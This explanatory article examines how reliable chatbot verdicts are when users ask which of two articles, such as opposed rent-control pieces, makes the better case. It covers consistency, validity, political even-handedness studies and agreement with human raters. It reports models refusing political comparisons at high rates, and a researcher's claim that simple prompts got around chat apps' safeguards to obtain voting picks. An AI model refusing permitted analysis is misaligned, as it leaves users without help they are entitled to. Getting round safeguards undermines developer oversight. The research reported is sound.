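# Asking a chatbot which of two articles makes the better case: how reliable the answer is and how to check it

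## What it means to ask which of two articles is better

A reader with two opposed articles on the same question can paste both into a chatbot and ask which makes the better case. The reply comes from a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text. The chatbot's verdict is any statement in the reply that one article is better or that neither is. Researchers also use LLMs to score texts or pick the better of two, often to grade other models' output, a practice they call "LLM-as-judge". Much of the evidence about chatbots' verdicts comes from their experiments.

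For example, a user might paste in two articles about rent control and ask which is more convincing. Rent control is a legal limit on how much landlords may charge or how fast they may raise the rent. Article A argues that a city should adopt it. The article opens with a tenant who must move away from her children's school because her rent has gone up by a third. It then reports that rents in one city with controls rose more slowly than elsewhere, and answers the objection that developers will stop building by proposing to exempt new homes. Article B argues that the city should not adopt rent control. It cites a review of about 200 studies and reports that most of those that examined the supply of rental housing found that it fell. The article ends there, without discussing tenants who face a move.

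Both articles are fictional, but each has real counterparts. *Rent Control Is Fine, Actually*, a piece in the magazine Current Affairs, is on A's side. The economist Konstantin Kholodilin wrote *Rent Control* (2024), a briefing on B's side, for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank that promotes the role of markets. He lists mostly harmful effects and urges policymakers to weigh costs and benefits before they introduce controls.

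### Four questions in one request

"More convincing" can stand for at least four questions:

- Which article would persuade more readers? The answer depends on who the readers are, and a survey could find it.
- Which article is better argued? The answer lies in the text: whether the reasons bear on the conclusion, whether they are enough to carry it, and whether the author meets the obvious objections.
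- Which article has better support from the evidence? To answer, someone has to compare the claims with research outside the article.
- Whose conclusion is right? Research alone cannot settle this, because both authors are writing about what the city should do.

Each article would persuade some readers. *Which factors affect public support for economic policies?* (Dolls, Schüle and Windsteiger, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 18,000 people in Germany. Respondents agreed less with rent control when told about its undesirable effects on prices and supply, which article B covers. They agreed more when told that it can keep low-income tenants from being displaced, which article A covers. How much people changed their views depended largely on their existing beliefs, which affected whether they found the information credible and politically neutral. Interests matter too. According to *Preferences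 for rent control*, another German study, homeowners oppose the policy far more strongly than renters do. A chatbot that names the more persuasive article has therefore assumed an audience, and the user in the example has not specified one.

Article A is arguably better argued. Its author raises a serious objection and replies to it. B's author goes from "supply falls" to "the city should not do it" without explaining why that loss outweighs the gain to tenants who could stay in their homes. An explanation might be easy to add, but the article doesn't include one.

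B has the better documentation. In Kholodilin's count of earlier studies, 12 of 16 on supply reported a reduction, and 14 of 17 on uncontrolled homes reported higher rents. But 56 of 65 studies found that controls lower rents in the homes they cover, so A's claim about rents also holds up, though A offers only one city as evidence. The two sets of findings are compatible, and Kholodilin concludes in *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (2024), the peer-reviewed article behind the briefing, that controls both slow the growth of controlled rents and have a wide range of adverse effects. Counts of studies show the direction of an effect but not its size, and he warns that they fall far short of a complete picture of the net effect.

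That leaves the conclusion, where people can disagree about facts, values and policy. A reader could therefore accept every figure in article B and still side with A. The factual questions include what happens to rents and building. The question of values is how much the security of present tenants should count against the interests of people still looking for a home. Kholodilin counts whether higher homeownership or lower inequality is a good thing among "political value judgements". The policy questions are what exactly the city would adopt and what it could do instead, such as housing allowances or social housing. A's author wants new homes exempt, and studies of stricter schemes may be a poor guide to that one. An Irish study, *Landlord size, rent controls, and rent pricing behaviour* (2026), describes the design of rent controls as actively debated across Europe.

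If the chatbot replies only "article B", the user cannot tell which of the four questions it has answered.

### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Scholars of argument divide quality somewhat differently. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories from Aristotle onward and proposed a taxonomy of 15 dimensions of quality, including overall quality. It is the field's most commonly adopted scheme, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), and many experiments with language models use it or a version of it. The taxonomy has three main branches.

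Logical quality, or cogency, requires premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to support it. "Most studies of rent control found less rental housing, so the supply here would probably shrink" is a fairly cogent argument, provided the city resembles the places in those studies. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is how well an argument persuades its intended audience through credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting style and good arrangement. The tenant at the start of article A serves this purpose. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how much an argument helps settle the disagreement in a way its audience can accept, which includes answering foreseeable objections. Article A's exemption for new homes answers one such objection.

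Ordinary arguments rarely rebut the objections a reader could foresee. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score texts from online debate portals, and 231 of the 304 argumentative texts received the lowest mark for doing this. Only one received the highest mark. Its author opposed a ban on plastic water bottles and answered the complaint about pollution by pointing to compostable bottles.

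The experts' scores for logic, rhetoric and dialectic tended to rise and fall together, but such scores can diverge with other judges and other measures. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Under the formal rules, a participant lost by conceding the opponent's claim or withdrawing their own. More than 3,000 crowdworkers also compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. The nine systems took the top nine places for persuasiveness, and the student who ranked first under the formal rules came 15th of 22. The formal ranking is less reliable than the persuasiveness ranking, because the language models partly judged their own defeats and might differ in how readily they concede. Robinson and colleagues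 ran no significance tests, and they tested none of the models that people mostly use in late 2026.

In the taxonomy, a premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief. Theorists use this standard instead of truth because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. An argument about rent control can therefore score well on logic and still rest on a figure that later turns out to be wrong. Even a high score on every dimension doesn't make the conclusion right. People with different values and experiences will also score the same argument differently, and *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* notes that they differ even on its logic.

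### How a chatbot arrives at a verdict

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process produces both the words "article B is more convincing" and the explanation around them. Many current models first generate some working, which the user may see only in part, and then generate the answer from text that includes that working.

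The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, so that it learns which continuations are likely. People or other models then compare candidate answers to the same request, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them or avoid taking sides, those answers become more probable.

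An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how such preferences can change how a model writes. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, write arguments about moral dilemmas from classic novels and then judge its own arguments in pairs. They used the winners as the target for further training. Over two passes through the dilemmas, the model's writing moved towards the prescriptive style it favoured as a judge, with "must" and "should" becoming more frequent and "because" less so.

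"All the text so far" includes the two articles and their order, the exact wording of the question, every earlier message in the conversation, and instructions from the developer that the user normally does not see. Some products add saved notes about the user or results from a web search. A user who complains about a landlord for ten minutes before pasting in the articles gives the model a different input than a user who starts a new conversation.

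A chatbot can give different verdicts on identical input because the software usually picks each token partly at random. If "A" has a probability of 40% and "B" of 60% at the decisive point, about four in ten attempts will favor A. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) gave each pair of arguments three times to 12 models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Olmo 2 and Command-R families, at a temperature of 1. The label changed between runs in at most 7.75% of cases. Chance therefore caused only modest variation, but the models compared single arguments and could answer only "A", "B" or "Tie". The study did not test whole articles, long conversations or the newest commercial models.

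### Consistency, validity and impartiality

A user who wonders whether a chatbot's verdict is reliable may have three different properties in mind.

Consistency means giving the same verdict when someone repeats, reorders or rewords the same comparison. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tests it by repeating a comparison ten times unchanged, repeating it ten more times with a meaningless 64-character string added to the instructions each time, and presenting the same two arguments in both orders. Validity means giving the verdict that an independent standard supports, such as human ratings or known facts. Impartiality means applying the same standard to both sides, whichever conclusion they defend. Specialists in measurement use "reliability" more narrowly. They link it to random error, which makes results vary from one attempt to the next, and treat systematic error, or bias, as a problem of validity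 (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025).

A judge can be perfectly consistent and have no validity. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They asked seven language models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. The models kept their verdict about 95% of the time after edits that should have made no difference, such as a change of layout, but changed it only about 32% of the time after edits that should have changed it. They responded more often when an edit made a claim broader than when it made the claim more emphatic. In article B, changing "may reduce supply in this city" to "reduces supply in every city" would make the claim broader, while changing it to "substantially and consistently reduces supply" would make it more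 emphatic. The test used single claims, so the percentages may not apply to pairs of articles.

Training can even improve consistency while validity gets worse. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested Gemma-4 4B after the self-judged training on difficult moral choices and counted flips, which are changes of verdict caused only by swapping the order of the options. Flips fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. On a separate test, in which the model had to pick the right moral for a fable from five options, accuracy also fell, from 56.5% to 53.4%, though this is a small drop in a small model.

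Asking a second chatbot does not solve the problem, because models can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three models to assess legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators did, but their judgements followed a shared pattern that did not match the humans'.

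Conversely, a chatbot can have some validity but little consistency, though one that was always right would also be consistent. Suppose B has the better evidence on housing supply, and a user asks ten times which article does. The chatbot answers "B" eight times and "A" twice. The majority answer is right, but a user who asks once has a one-in-five chance of getting the wrong answer. Repeating the question helps only against random errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that a preference for whichever text comes first can also bias the majority answer.

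Impartiality is separate from consistency and validity. A coin toss treats A and B alike but is neither consistent nor valid. A chatbot might instead demand sources from A's author and accept B's claims on trust because they match what it already treats as true. On housing supply, it would still reach the right verdict every time. The double standard would show only if the two authors traded places, so that the well-sourced article favoured rent control and the poorly sourced one opposed it. An impartial judge would then switch sides on the question of evidence. Impartiality also doesn't require a draw. If B's author has better evidence on supply, a judge who holds both articles to the same standard will find for B.

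## When the chatbot declines to choose

When a user asks which of the two rent-control articles is better, the chatbot may not give a verdict at all. Its reply can take four forms:

- A refusal: "I don't take positions on political issues." The user learns nothing about either article.
- A summary of both sides: "Article A stresses tenants' security, and article B stresses the supply of housing." The reply describes the articles but doesn't compare them.
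- A hedged verdict: "B has somewhat better evidence, although it covers supply and little else."
- A plain verdict: "B has the better evidence."

"The articles are equally good" is also a plain verdict, because it is a claim about quality and can be wrong. A summary of both sides contains no such claim, even if it sounds like a careful assessment. A hedged verdict is often the most accurate reply, since one article can be better in some ways and worse in others. It is too hedged if the user can't tell which article the chatbot favours, or on what point.

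How often a chatbot refuses depends heavily on the model. *LLMs as voting advice machines* gave models a voter's description of their political views and asked which party the voter should choose. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 6.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 91.7%. Newer models such as GPT-5.2 tended to refuse more often than older ones such as GPT-4o. Voting advice is a more sensitive request than a comparison of two articles, so chatbots may refuse less often in the rent-control example.

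### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's instructions for a particular product, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and a user can override them if the context makes clear that they want something else.

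OpenAI uses politics as an example of why models need such defaults. A model that discusses politics has to combine a neutral stance with helping the user explore ideas, and its behaviour would be less predictable if it had to work out the balance each time. Neutrality is therefore a starting point, and a user can move the model away from it by asking for a verdict, unless a higher-ranking instruction rules this out.

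OpenAI does not treat silence as automatically neutral. An early 2025 edition of its Model Spec included the statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI's stated aim in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* is to help users make their own best decisions without steering them. These principles can conflict when a user pastes in two political articles, because a plain verdict might steer the user and a refusal might serve an agenda. OpenAI calls the Spec "inherently underspecified", after finding that a model has to interpret it to apply it.

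The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully match it. OpenAI also keeps revising the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* list an 18 August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a user who asks which article proves that rent control ruined the city's housing is assuming that one of them does, which may be false.

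Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) that includes guidance on political even-handedness. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this guidance on Claude models. Their tone became more consistent between left-wing and right-wing subjects, but their answers became less helpful at roughly the same rate.

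### How paired prompts measure even-handedness

A single reply rarely shows whether a model treats both political sides equally well. Researchers therefore compare its replies to matching requests. For rent control, the procedure would be:

1. Write two requests that differ only in the side they take, such as "Write a persuasive essay for rent control" and "Write a persuasive essay against rent control".
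2. Send each request in a separate conversation.
3. Compare the replies. Did the model help with both, and was the help equally good?
4. Repeat this for many issues and calculate how often the model treated the two sides comparably.

Judy Hanwen Shen, Ruth Appel and colleagues published a set of such pairs for Anthropic in 2025. A model does well on even-handedness if it helps both sides with acceptable requests and declines both sides' unacceptable ones. Anthropic separately scores how often the model refuses and whether its replies acknowledge opposing perspectives. The separate scores matter because a model can treat both sides equally and still be unhelpful. It could turn down most requests from both sides, which would show up in its refusal score, or write two equally good essays that mention no counterarguments, which would give it a poor score on opposing perspectives.

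Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's pairs on several recent models. They also developed two measures, using 50 pairs of subjects such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and the right to bear arms. Another model scores "sentiment consistency" by comparing the tone and framing of the two replies, looking for 38 techniques such as selective caveats. It scores "helpfulness consistency" by rating how direct and substantial each reply is.

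| Model | Even-handedness | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The columns use different scales, so a 50-point gap between two of them has no exact meaning. A model can offer both sides similar help and still treat them differently in its wording. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed many harms and attributed them to the religion and its institutions. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and attributed the harms mainly to particular laws, movements and interpretations.

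Small changes of emphasis can have a similar effect when a chatbot compares articles. "A is moving, but it relies on one city" leaves a worse impression of article A than "A relies on one city, but it is moving", although both make the same two points.

The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading, because the measure is an average over single replies and doesn't directly compare the two sides. GPT-5.5 was also both the judge and one of the models tested, although Phan and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same with other judges. Scores can also change from one version of a model to the next. Grok 4.3 did worse than the older Grok 4.1 Fast on both new measures.

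None of the three scores measures whether a reply is true. They also provide little direct evidence about verdicts on two articles, because each request covers only one side and the model never has to choose between them. A model with an even-handedness score of 90% could still pick the weaker of two articles in nearly every comparison.

Training can reduce the imbalance. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on about 1,000 prompts and rewarded replies that were both balanced and helpful. Its even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and its sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5%. They rewarded the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, and they note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position.

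### Answers that both sides approve of

Paired prompts rely on a researcher or another model to judge fairness. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, instead asked people on both sides of an issue. Their definition of a neutral answer to a controversial question about values first excludes any answer if another would win more approval from one side without losing approval from the other. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one has the smallest gap in approval, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores from 0 to 1.

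Both conditions are necessary. An answer that everyone dislikes equally has no gap, but it fails the first condition if another answer would please both sides more.

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that sharply divide Americans, such as abortion, immigration and gun control. They took ten questions on each issue from Reddit posts, some neutral and some politically charged. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. 7,434 people in the United States stated their own positions and rated four answers each, without knowing which model had written them.

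The balanced answer scored 0.68 on average among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. It came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%. Grok's usual answers were just as even, at 0.60 and 0.61, but both sides liked them less. GPT-5.4's usual answers had the largest gap, at 0.60 and 0.72, and those of Claude, Gemini and Llama also scored higher with the liberal side. All five developers have released newer models since, so these gaps may have changed.

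On average, people rated a balanced answer less than 10% lower than one that took their own side. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues attribute such gaps to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side. People who disliked a balanced answer were more likely to complain of false "both-sides-ism" than those who disliked a model's usual answer.

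These results support summarizing both sides when someone asks a chatbot about a policy, but they are weaker support for doing so when someone asks which of two articles is better. The participants were rating answers to other people's questions, and none had asked for a verdict and failed to get one. One participant liked an answer from Grok on gun control because it stated its position immediately.

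In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) examined what models write when users give them a task. They took 107 policy proposals, such as an aviation tax and a third legal gender, from online voter guides for the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks and with neutral, positive and negative wording, then sent all 24,717 resulting prompts to six models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4.3 and the GPT model then behind ChatGPT.

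No model clearly preferred a party. The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were closest to all six models, but no model's distances from the parties differed by a statistically significant amount. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. ChatGPT's model more often produced neutral or ambivalent text, and Grok differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models mostly complied when researchers told them to argue for or against a proposal.

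An average near the middle is little help to a user with a single pair of articles. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a model can look neutral on a left–right scale while writing pro-environmental text about climate and tough-on-crime text about gangs. They sent each request on its own, but a real conversation may already contain signs of the user's politics.

The task makes a difference too. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions* describes a Washington Post test that used short political questions. OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different questions in different countries, and possibly different versions of the models. But a user can't assume that a chatbot that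 writes balanced essays will also give balanced answers to short questions.

### What a forced choice reveals

A user who doesn't want a summary of both sides can use a forced choice, an instruction that requires the model to name one side instead of giving a balanced answer. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used one in a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. The researchers asked models whom to vote for and added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

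IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. The test put the question to the models through the interface that developers use to build them into their own products.

The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. An OpenAI spokesperson said the study doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the apps' safeguards and that the recommendations then largely matched his earlier results. OpenAI's ranking of instructions may explain the difference, because instructions the company adds to its app would outrank a user's demand for a name.

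The answer a model gives when forced to choose may not reflect a real preference. Many studies that find a left-wing lean use questionnaires in which a model has to agree or disagree with statements such as "The government should regulate corporations more" and cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) argues that the model's answers may then happen to match positions that the questionnaire counts as progressive, although the model shows no such lean when it can answer freely.

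Tam's own experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, before and after the training that makes a model follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Tam used tweets by members of Congress to identify a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text, and had both versions continue 84 opening phrases, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The earlier version often wrote like a campaigner. The later version gave balanced text on every political topic, and its scores on the partisan pattern fell within a range less than a quarter as wide.

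The partisan pattern was still there, however, and Tam concludes that training had largely disconnected it from what the model wrote. A model that writes balanced text can therefore still contain something partisan. The internal scores are not a simple measure of hidden preference either, since almost all of the later version's scores fell on the Republican side, yet its text did not lean to the right.

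Grok and GPT leaned in opposite directions on the same question, so the format alone can't have caused the lean. A further test on 30 races, with web search off, helps to explain the difference. When Parikh supplied the candidates' names, OpenAI's model chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok chose three Democrats and declined 27 times, so its Republican lean had disappeared.

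The lean in OpenAI's model seems to come mostly from the model itself, while Grok's came from what it searched for and found. With search on, Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers. It also looked up immigration, taxes and crime more often than ChatGPT, which concentrated on healthcare and abortion. Thirty races are a small sample, but the difference between the models is large.

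Tam's explanation can still hold if different models lean in different ways, because the result depends on each model's training as well as on the question. It also predicts that the lean will change with the wording, which a test with a single wording cannot check. But it cannot explain every finding of a lean, because Stray and colleagues found that the usual answers of four of the five models did better with liberals when the models wrote freely. The Swedish study, which also let the models write freely, found no clear preference for a party. A forced choice can expose a real tendency in a particular system, but it doesn't show how strong the tendency is or where it came from.

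Instructing a chatbot to choose between two articles can hide how strong its preference is. If a model would pick B over A 51% of the time, a forced choice produces a plain "B" in about half of all attempts, and that reply looks exactly like one from a model that would pick B 99% of the time. Without the instruction, the user might have learned that the articles were close.

### When neutrality becomes false balance

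Neutrality is appropriate when a question is open, but there is more than one test for that. A question may be open because informed people disagree about it, because the evidence doesn't settle it, or because the answer turns on values. These tests often give different results:

| Question | Do informed people disagree? | Does the evidence leave it open? | Does it turn on values? |
|---|---|---|---|
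| Is climate change occurring? | No | No | No |
| Does rent control tend to reduce the supply of rental housing? | Some do | Mostly not | No |
| How much would this city's scheme reduce supply? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should this city adopt rent control? | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Was slavery wrong? | No | Evidence alone cannot settle it | Yes |

Informed disagreement is fairly easy to observe, but someone has to decide who counts as informed and how much dissent is enough to call a question open. The general effect of rent control on supply is a hard case. If the four dissenting studies in Kholodilin's count are enough, most questions in social science are open. If the chatbot instead treats the majority finding as settled, it may overlook that the minority could have examined better-designed schemes. It can avoid both mistakes by reporting that most studies found a reduction and some did not.

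The state of the evidence is a better guide to factual questions, though evidence can settle one part of a question and leave another open. It is fairly clear whether rent control raises or lowers supply, but not how much article A's scheme would change it. On that point, the chatbot should say that the evidence is thin. Thin evidence doesn't mean that both authors are equally right, and new research could change the answer.

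The values test protects the user's right to disagree with the chatbot about what matters, but on its own it treats too many questions as open. Whether slavery was wrong is a question of values, but a summary that gave both sides equal weight would be indefensible. Slavery differs from rent control because informed people no longer disagree about it. However, one person's certainty isn't enough to settle a question of values. One of Stray and colleagues' participants rejected a balanced answer because "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Plenty of informed people support vouchers, so the balanced answer was reasonable.

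A sensible rule is for the chatbot to stay neutral on a question of values when informed people disagree about it, and on a question of fact when the evidence is unsettled. If the evidence clearly favours one position, presenting both as equally supported is false balance.

Approval ratings cannot detect this reliably. Stray and colleagues limited their definition to disputes about values, asking people whether they favour carbon taxes, not whether climate change is occurring. They suggest that the need to satisfy both sides will also encourage factual accuracy, but their study didn't test factual disputes. Trying to satisfy both sides could instead make answers less accurate, because if many people on one side reject a well-established fact, a vague answer might get more equal approval than an accurate one.

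Only article B cites research on housing supply, so the chatbot would create a false balance if it said the two rent-control articles were equally well documented on that point. It would make the opposite mistake if it concluded from B's better evidence on supply that the city should reject rent control, because that conclusion also depends on values.

A controversial subject is also a poor reason to refuse the whole comparison. Whether the city should adopt rent control is an open question, but a chatbot can tell from the text that article B doesn't answer the obvious objections. It can say so, rate B's evidence on supply as the stronger of the two, and leave the policy decision to the user.

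## How closely its verdicts match human judgement

Researchers usually test whether a chatbot's verdicts are valid by comparing them with human judgements. The comparison is only as reliable as those judgements, and people often disagree about which of two arguments is better.

### How often people agree with one another

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, asked 288 people in the United States to read pairs of short arguments and choose the more persuasive one. A language model wrote the arguments, which all called for a ban on single-use plastics. Each person judged 10 of the 50 pairs, so each pair received about 58 judgements. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

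Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after correcting for chance. It is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Here it was 0.118.

This much disagreement limits how often any judge can agree with individual readers. On average, 65% of participants chose the more popular argument in a pair, so a chatbot that always picked the popular argument would still disagree with about one reader in three. It would, however, agree with the majority 100% of the time. A claim that a chatbot "agrees with humans" 70% of the time could therefore be impressive or mediocre, depending on whether it means individual readers or the majority.

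GPT-5-mini chose the majority's favourite in 72% of the pairs, while the average participant sided with the majority 65% of the time. The seven-point difference comes from only 50 pairs and could be luck. On this topic, at least, the model was about as good a guide to the majority's view as one more participant would have been. Bamberger and colleagues compare the 72% with the 56% agreement between two people, which is less fair because a majority is easier to match than another individual.

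Experts can disagree about which argument is more persuasive. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two expert annotators compared pairs of legal arguments written by different models and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (56%). Both experts rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as did the language models that acted as judges. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither expert ranked those last.

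In both studies, the two arguments in a pair defended the same side. Readers might agree less about articles on opposite sides, because they could start out favouring the one that matches their own views. But they might agree more if the articles differ more in quality.

### Judging the quality of an argument

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared two sizes of Gemma-4 with human raters on a much larger set of arguments. The 15,000 pairs covered 15 topics and came from a collection in which crowdworkers had rated each argument separately. An argument's score was its weighted share of favourable ratings, from 0 to 1. The higher-scoring argument counted as the crowd's winner, and the gap between the scores showed how clear the crowd's preference was. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and its verdict counted as held if it chose the same argument both times.

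| | Gemma-4 4B | Gemma-4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Held verdicts that matched the crowd, all pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Held verdicts that matched the crowd, near-ties (gap of 0.25 or less) | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Held verdicts that matched the crowd, clearest pairs (gap above 0.75) | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Flips, near-ties | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Flips, clearest pairs | 22.7% | 2.6% |

The models' held verdicts nearly always matched the crowd's winner when the crowd was most decided, but matched it little more often than a coin toss would when the crowd was almost evenly divided. A different group of crowdworkers might have picked a different winner in those near-ties, so the poor result there isn't simply a failure of the models.

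The 31B model was only slightly better than the 4B model at picking the crowd's winner, but it flipped far less often. When it did flip, the crowd had usually found the two arguments fairly close, whereas the 4B model flipped on more than a fifth of even the clearest pairs.

The 80.4% figure excludes the pairs on which the 31B model didn't hold a verdict. These were 10.7% of the total, and nearly all were flips. Across all pairs, the model held a verdict that matched the crowd's about 72% of the time. Someone who asks only once can't tell whether the verdict would flip if the articles were swapped. But the model picks the crowd's winner in one of the two orders of each flipped pair, so asking once would match the crowd about 77% of the time.

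The 31B model also agreed with experts, about as closely as they agreed with one another. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it on the texts that three experts had scored for Wachsmuth and colleagues. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two judges put the texts in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The model's tau with each expert was between 0.45 and 0.47, and the experts' tau with one another ranged from 0.43 to 0.55.

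The two models seem to have used different standards for "better". When they also judged logic, rhetoric and dialectic separately, the 4B model's overall verdict agreed most often with its verdict on rhetoric, and the 31B model's with its verdict on logic. A user who asks two chatbots which article is better may therefore get verdicts based on different criteria.

Older models did worse in the study by Ocampo and colleagues, whose standard was also harder to match. They used 13,952 comparisons of 1,271 arguments. Only one crowdworker judged each comparison, choosing "A", "B" or "Tie". The best of their 12 models, Llama-70B, agreed with the crowdworker 52.9% of the time after seeing three worked examples on the same topic. Random guessing agreed 35.8% of the time, and always answering "A", the crowdworkers' most frequent choice, would have agreed about 47% of the time.

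The results were almost identical for logic, rhetoric and dialectic. More detailed instructions hardly helped either. When the researchers broke each dimension into its components and told Llama-70B to consider them, agreement was 52.4%, compared with 52.3% for a plain question.

Combining many comparisons gives a fuller picture than single ones. Ocampo and colleagues ranked the arguments twice, once from the crowdworkers' choices and once from Llama-70B's. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength, γ, chosen to fit the observed wins and losses. The probability that argument i beats argument j is then γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ), so an argument with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.477, where 1 would mean identical order. Llama-70B's choices partly reflected what people value in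 arguments, but many arguments ranked quite differently on the two lists.

All these texts are much shorter than a typical article. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 debate speeches averaging 614 words, closer to the length of an opinion piece. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech in support of its topic. The researchers put the same question to 23 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

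The researchers measured agreement in two ways. First, they replaced one member of each pair of human annotators with a model and checked whether agreement rose or fell. Some models agreed with the remaining person about as well as the replaced person had, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed slightly better. Second, they compared each model's scores with the average of the 15 human scores. Larger models generally came closer to the human ranking, although o3 did worse than its other abilities would suggest.

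A model can do well on the first measure, which is how closely its use of the scale matches people's, and badly on the second, which is whether it puts the speeches in the right order. Llama 3.1 8B beat the larger Llama 3.1 70B on the first and lost to it on the second. Strong models tended to get the order right but gave lower scores than people did. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, much as people did, but it gave speeches written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. If a chatbot gives article A 6 out of 10 and article B 8, its ranking of B above A is therefore more trustworthy than the marks themselves.

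The range of quality probably made the speeches easier to rank. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, and six now-outdated automatic systems produced the rest. Two published articles on rent control are likely to be much closer in quality than an expert's speech and one by GPT-2, and the Gemma-4 results show how quickly agreement falls as the gap narrows. Sternlicht and colleagues also had the best judges score new speeches by GPT-4.1, and every judge rated them above the human experts' speeches. People did not rate the new speeches, so the higher scores may reflect better work or may only show that the judges favour the way language models write.

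### What happened when training reduced flips

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained Gemma-4 4B on arguments it had picked as winners, which halved its flips on difficult moral choices but slightly lowered its accuracy on fables.

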